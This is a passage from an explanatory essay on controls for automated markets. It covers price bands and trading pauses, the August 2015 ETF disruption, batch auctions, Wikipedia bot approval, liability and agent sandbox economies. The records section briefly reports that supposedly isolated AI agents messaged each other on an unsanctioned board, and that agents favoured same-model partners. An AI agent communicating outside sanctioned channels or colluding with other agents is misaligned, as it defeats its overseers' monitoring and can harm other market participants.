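After that crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares, and in April 2013 they began to replace these with a rule called limit up-limit down. The rule, set out in the LULD Plan, prevents trades outside a price band based on each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band for shares above $3 is 5 percent on either side for large companies and 10 percent for most others.

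A share in a large company with an average price of $25.00 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose a program wants to sell 1,000 of these shares, and the waiting offers to buy are for 400 at $24.90, 300 at $24.10, and a placeholder at one cent:

1. The program sells 700 shares at the two ordinary prices.
2. It cannot sell to the placeholder, which is outside the band, so it offers the remaining 300 shares at $23.75.
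3. The lowest offer to sell is now at the edge of the band, which starts a 15-second countdown. If buyers take all 300 shares in that time, or the program cancels its offer, trading continues.
4. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

The band moves with the average. If the average falls to $24.00, the new band runs from $22.80 to $25.20. A share can still lose half its value in a day, but a single sell order can't drop its price to one cent for lack of buyers.

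The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the rule permanent after six years of trials. It cites evidence that more than 90 percent of the countdowns ended within five seconds, so most gaps in trading closed without a pause. Exchanges also had fewer days when they cancelled many trades in the same share. SEC economists found that the rule reduced extreme temporary price swings, though the result depended on their method. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades among smaller companies' shares than under the earlier system. The SEC thought faulty reference prices, since corrected, might explain this.

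### When pauses delayed the recovery

The rule had its hardest early test on Monday 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply as the market opened. The most actively traded fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. It had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, but many other funds took longer to recover.

These were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like those of a company. Normally, arbitrage firms keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not begun trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Global X, which issues such funds, says market makers could not price the funds reliably, so they offered worse prices or stopped offering to buy. Some funds traded more than 40 percent away from the value of their holdings.

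InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. But 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

The pauses applied to rising prices as well as falling ones. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60 percent of them came when prices were recovering from their lows. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 a share, but its price has dropped to $60 and the band is now centred there. With a 10 percent band, the price can rise only to $66 before trading pauses. If it reopens there, it can then rise to $72.60, and so on. Even if trading always reopens at the top of the previous band, the price needs four pauses, or 20 minutes, to get back to $95. With a 5 percent band, it needs nine pauses, or 45 minutes.

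That morning in 2015, the price bands halved in width at 9:45, which made recovery harder for funds whose prices were still far too low. Exchanges also had no common procedure for reopening after a pause, as the fund industry's association, ICI, complained. Buyers could not count on prices matching across exchanges.

Heavy selling and a shortage of buyers came before the trading pauses of August 24th, 2015, and triggered them. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) studied 926 funds, 231 of which paused at least once, and compared trading and waiting offers that morning with the four previous Mondays. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest drops in the number of waiting offers were five times as likely to pause as the quarter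 with the smallest drops.

Missing share prices do not fully explain the shortage of buyers either. Nadig notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also fell well below the value of its holdings, although it held no shares listed in New York. The pauses probably then slowed the recovery, but nobody can observe how the same funds would have traded without them.

Traders disagreed about the remedy. Repeated pauses kept arbitrage firms out of the market, which suggests allowing fewer pauses. But InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying shares to settle, so trading in some funds stopped again almost immediately.

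A separate circuit breaker, which would have paused the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent, did not trigger. It worked as designed, but the published index it relied on used Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet opened. The summary of the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, puts the index's largest fall at 5.2 percent. At current prices, the shares in the main S&P 500 fund had lost 8 percent.

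Since November 2017, trading has resumed after a pause only after the listing exchange has held a reopening auction. If the auction can't find a price within its permitted range, the exchange extends it and widens the range step by step. In the $60 example, the price could now return to $95 in one long auction instead of a series of short trading periods. The 2019 amendment also removed the extra-wide bands at the opening, which ended the sudden narrowing at 9:45. The exchanges reported that the new reopening process worked well in a volatile period in February 2018. But when the SEC approved the 2019 amendment, there had not been another day like 24 August, and the exchanges had not yet published a full analysis of the reopening changes.

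### Cancelling trades and checking prices

US exchanges have rules, separate from price bands, for cancelling clearly erroneous trades. In 2019, exchanges could still use these rules to cancel a trade made inside the band. A securities industry group asked the SEC to support a simpler system in which every trade inside the band would stand. Knowing that trades will stand can keep buyers in the market during a crash. Fear of cancelled trades was one reason market makers withdrew in 2010.

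Online shops can apply a similar band by holding back any price far from what a product normally costs. If the shop uses last week's average as the reference price, a fast spiral will stand out, but a slow one may not, because the average rises along with the price. If it uses the lowest price on another site, that price may itself be a bot's mistake.

Cancelling an order is also more useful before dispatch than after it. A marketplace could hold an order for an hour if the item is priced at less than a tenth of its usual price, giving the seller time to object. Buyers would rarely notice the delay, because shipping takes much longer. An hour's hold would be useless for a futures contract, which bots may resell many times within a minute.

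### Trading in batches

Bands and pauses interrupt trading only when prices move too far. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed changing how trading works at all times, so that bots would gain little from being slightly faster than their rivals.

Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $40.00, and news then raises their value to $40.05. The market maker's bot tries to cancel the offer while nine other bots try to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise, the market maker loses $5. To cover such losses, it has to offer worse prices to everybody.

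In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all matching orders at a single price. The market maker usually has time to cancel its order. If it is too slow, the nine other bots have to outbid each other for the same 100 shares, which pushes the price close to $40.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

Budish and his co-authors compared the E-mini futures contract with the largest fund tracking the same index. Faster bots cut the duration of the typical price gap between the two from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from each gap hardly changed.

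Bots might still race to send their orders at the end of each interval, like snipers on eBay, but speed would matter much less. A bot that was a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals could exploit that lead only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which is 0.1 percent of the time.

Coordination between exchanges is a bigger difficulty. If one exchange switches to batches while others trade continuously, prices elsewhere will change between its batches, and traders who want an immediate answer can leave. Exchanges also sell fast connections and data, so they profit from the race for speed. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches for many years, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

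Batch auctions would not have supplied the missing buyers in 2010 or 2015. They could give market makers a little more time to check prices, but an interval of a tenth of a second is too short for a person to make a decision. The auction after a five-minute pause is also a batch auction, with an interval long enough for people to take part.

Batches remove the advantage of going first only if everyone in the batch trades at the same price. Ethereum's blocks do not work this way, because the trades in a block still take place one after another.

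### How Wikipedia approves its bots

Wikipedia relies on its volunteers to control bots. On the English edition, a bot's owner describes the planned task in public, and members of the Bot Approvals Group decide whether to allow it, usually after a limited trial. The bot edits from its own labelled account, and an administrator can block it if it malfunctions. Anyone can look up its edits and reverse them.

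Even so, approved bots often undid each other's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, across 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of three times. The researchers concluded that fights between bots could last for years.

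Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found that most edits in which one bot undid another's work were routine maintenance. For example, the page "NYC" might redirect readers to "New York". If editors rename the "New York" page to "New York City", a bot updates the redirect. If they later restore the old name, a second bot changes the redirect back. In the records, the second bot undoes the first bot's work, but both edits were correct when the bots made them.

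Geiger and Halfaker's explanation is more convincing, because a count of reverts includes both conflicts and updates. They found some real conflicts, but these were rare. Bots also make far more edits than most people, so more reverts per bot is not surprising.

Wikipedia's system would be hard to copy in a marketplace. Its bot owners work on the same encyclopedia and can openly discuss how their programs should behave. Two competing sellers who discussed their repricers' settings might be fixing prices, as GB eye and Trod did. A marketplace could still require an owner to register a bot, test it on a few products, and provide a contact who can stop it.

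### Identification, records and liability

The European Union's 2014 Markets in Financial Instruments Directive already requires financial trading venues to be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one, and who is responsible. An exchange can then trace a faulty bot directly to its owner.

Showing the same information to every trader can be harmful. The poster sellers used Amazon's seller numbers to avoid competing with each other. In the simulated Diagon market, agents favoured partners running on the same model as themselves once they could see which model each agent used. A platform can avoid both problems by recording bots' identities without showing them to other bots.

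Useful records have to link each action to the program and instructions behind it. Knight could see that it was accumulating shares but not which system had bought them. For language-model agents, records also need to include the owner's instructions, since a strange purchase may be exactly what the owner requested. A platform's records cover only the channels it monitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

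Liability is simplest when one bot is clearly at fault. For *The Making of a Fly*, either seller could have argued that its own pricing rule was harmless and that the other seller's rule had caused the spiral. Both would have been partly right, because the price rose only when the two rules interacted. A law could avoid this dispute by requiring each bot's owner to maintain certain controls, such as a price ceiling. Proving that a seller had no ceiling is much easier than dividing the blame for a feedback loop. The SEC took a similar approach when it penalised Knight for inadequate controls.

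Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important automated systems and licences for the people or companies that build or use them. Regulators could withdraw a licence after serious harm, as they do with dangerous drivers. To protect trade secrets and spare small firms, the register could cover only large or risky systems. Licensing could apply more widely, because Chiodo and Müller expect it to cost relatively little. For a shop with one subscription repricer, even a short course and exam might cost more than the harm the repricer is likely to cause, so licensing the repricing company would probably make more sense.

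### Why bots that pass their own tests can still fail together

Profnath's and bordeebook's programs would each have passed a simple test against a rival with a fixed price. If the rival charged $100, profnath's program would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Only a test with both programs responding to each other would have revealed the price spiral.

The number of such tests grows quickly. Each of *n* bots can meet *n* − 1 others, and counting every pair once gives:

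pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

| Bots | Tests of one bot alone | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Checking sellers in pairs can also miss a loop. If three sellers each follow the next one's price in a circle, they form a loop that no two of them would form alone.

Most of these combinations never occur, since a bot that sells books rarely reacts to one that sells shoes. Many bots also run the same software. If all the sellers on a site use one of five repricers, there are only 15 combinations to test, including each repricer paired with itself. The sellers' settings add many more, but a tester can concentrate on extreme settings, such as a large markup with no maximum price.

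Chiodo and Müller argue from the number of pairs of systems that partial measures can achieve a lot. If regulators make half of all systems safe, only pairs within the other half remain dangerous, about a quarter of the original number. With 20 systems, making 10 safe leaves 45 of the 190 pairs dangerous. By the same reasoning, making 10 percent of systems safe removes 19 percent of the dangerous pairs.

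This works only if one safe bot is enough to make a pair safe. One is often enough in a two-bot price spiral, because a ceiling on either program limits both prices. But one well-behaved market maker could not have stopped the 2010 crash, and one careful buyer in BazaarBench would not have stopped a seller from promising the same tablet to others. Registration alone doesn't change how a bot behaves, so the reduction also depends on what regulators do with the register.

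Chiodo and Müller's argument about human monitoring is stronger. If the fly-book programs had completed ten rounds a second, a $20 book would have cost about $2.9 million after five seconds. (Chiodo and Müller get $2.6 million because they use 0.9963 for profnath's multiplier, whereas Eisen recorded 0.9983.) A person could set the limits in advance and investigate afterwards, but software would have to stop the loop.

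*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals clash, and in collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others. The right control depends on the type of failure. Better communication can help two agents avoid promising the same item, but it can also help two sellers agree on a high price.

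The report also lists conditions that make failures more likely, including missing information, unstable feedback and networks through which problems spread. It argues that developers should test AI systems in groups as well as individually. But a group test can reveal only the failures that occur in the chosen group. Collusion between learning programs can break down when they meet unfamiliar rivals, so a test with the wrong partners could miss a danger or exaggerate it.

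### Separating agent markets from the wider economy

When nobody can test every combination, a platform can try to limit how far a failure spreads. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economies" for networks of markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them deliberately and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the outside economy and vice versa. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to develop by accident unless someone intervenes.

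One proposal is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. For example, if 1,000 owners can each convert at most $50 a day, no more than $50,000 can leave the agent market in a day, whatever happens to prices inside it. The platform would have to set this limit beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can read one.

Complete separation would make the market useless, since its purpose is to get people goods and services. Partial separation is hard to maintain because each owner gains by letting an agent trade more freely, while everyone bears the risk of a wider failure. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe permeability as a collective problem that no single company can solve.

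They also expect a new kind of race, which they call high-frequency negotiation. If agents that make more offers get better deals, owners will pay for faster agents and more computing power, and those who cannot afford them will do worse. A platform could limit the number of offers per sale or collect them in batches, but neither measure would help an owner whose agent negotiates badly.

The paper proposes a separate currency for agents but reports no trial showing that it would contain a failure. One of its examples suggests a weakness. In it, two personal assistants bid for the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives agent currency as compensation. A limit on converting that currency would contain the effects of a collapse in its value, but if a faulty booking agent promised the same room to both travellers, one of them would still be left without it.
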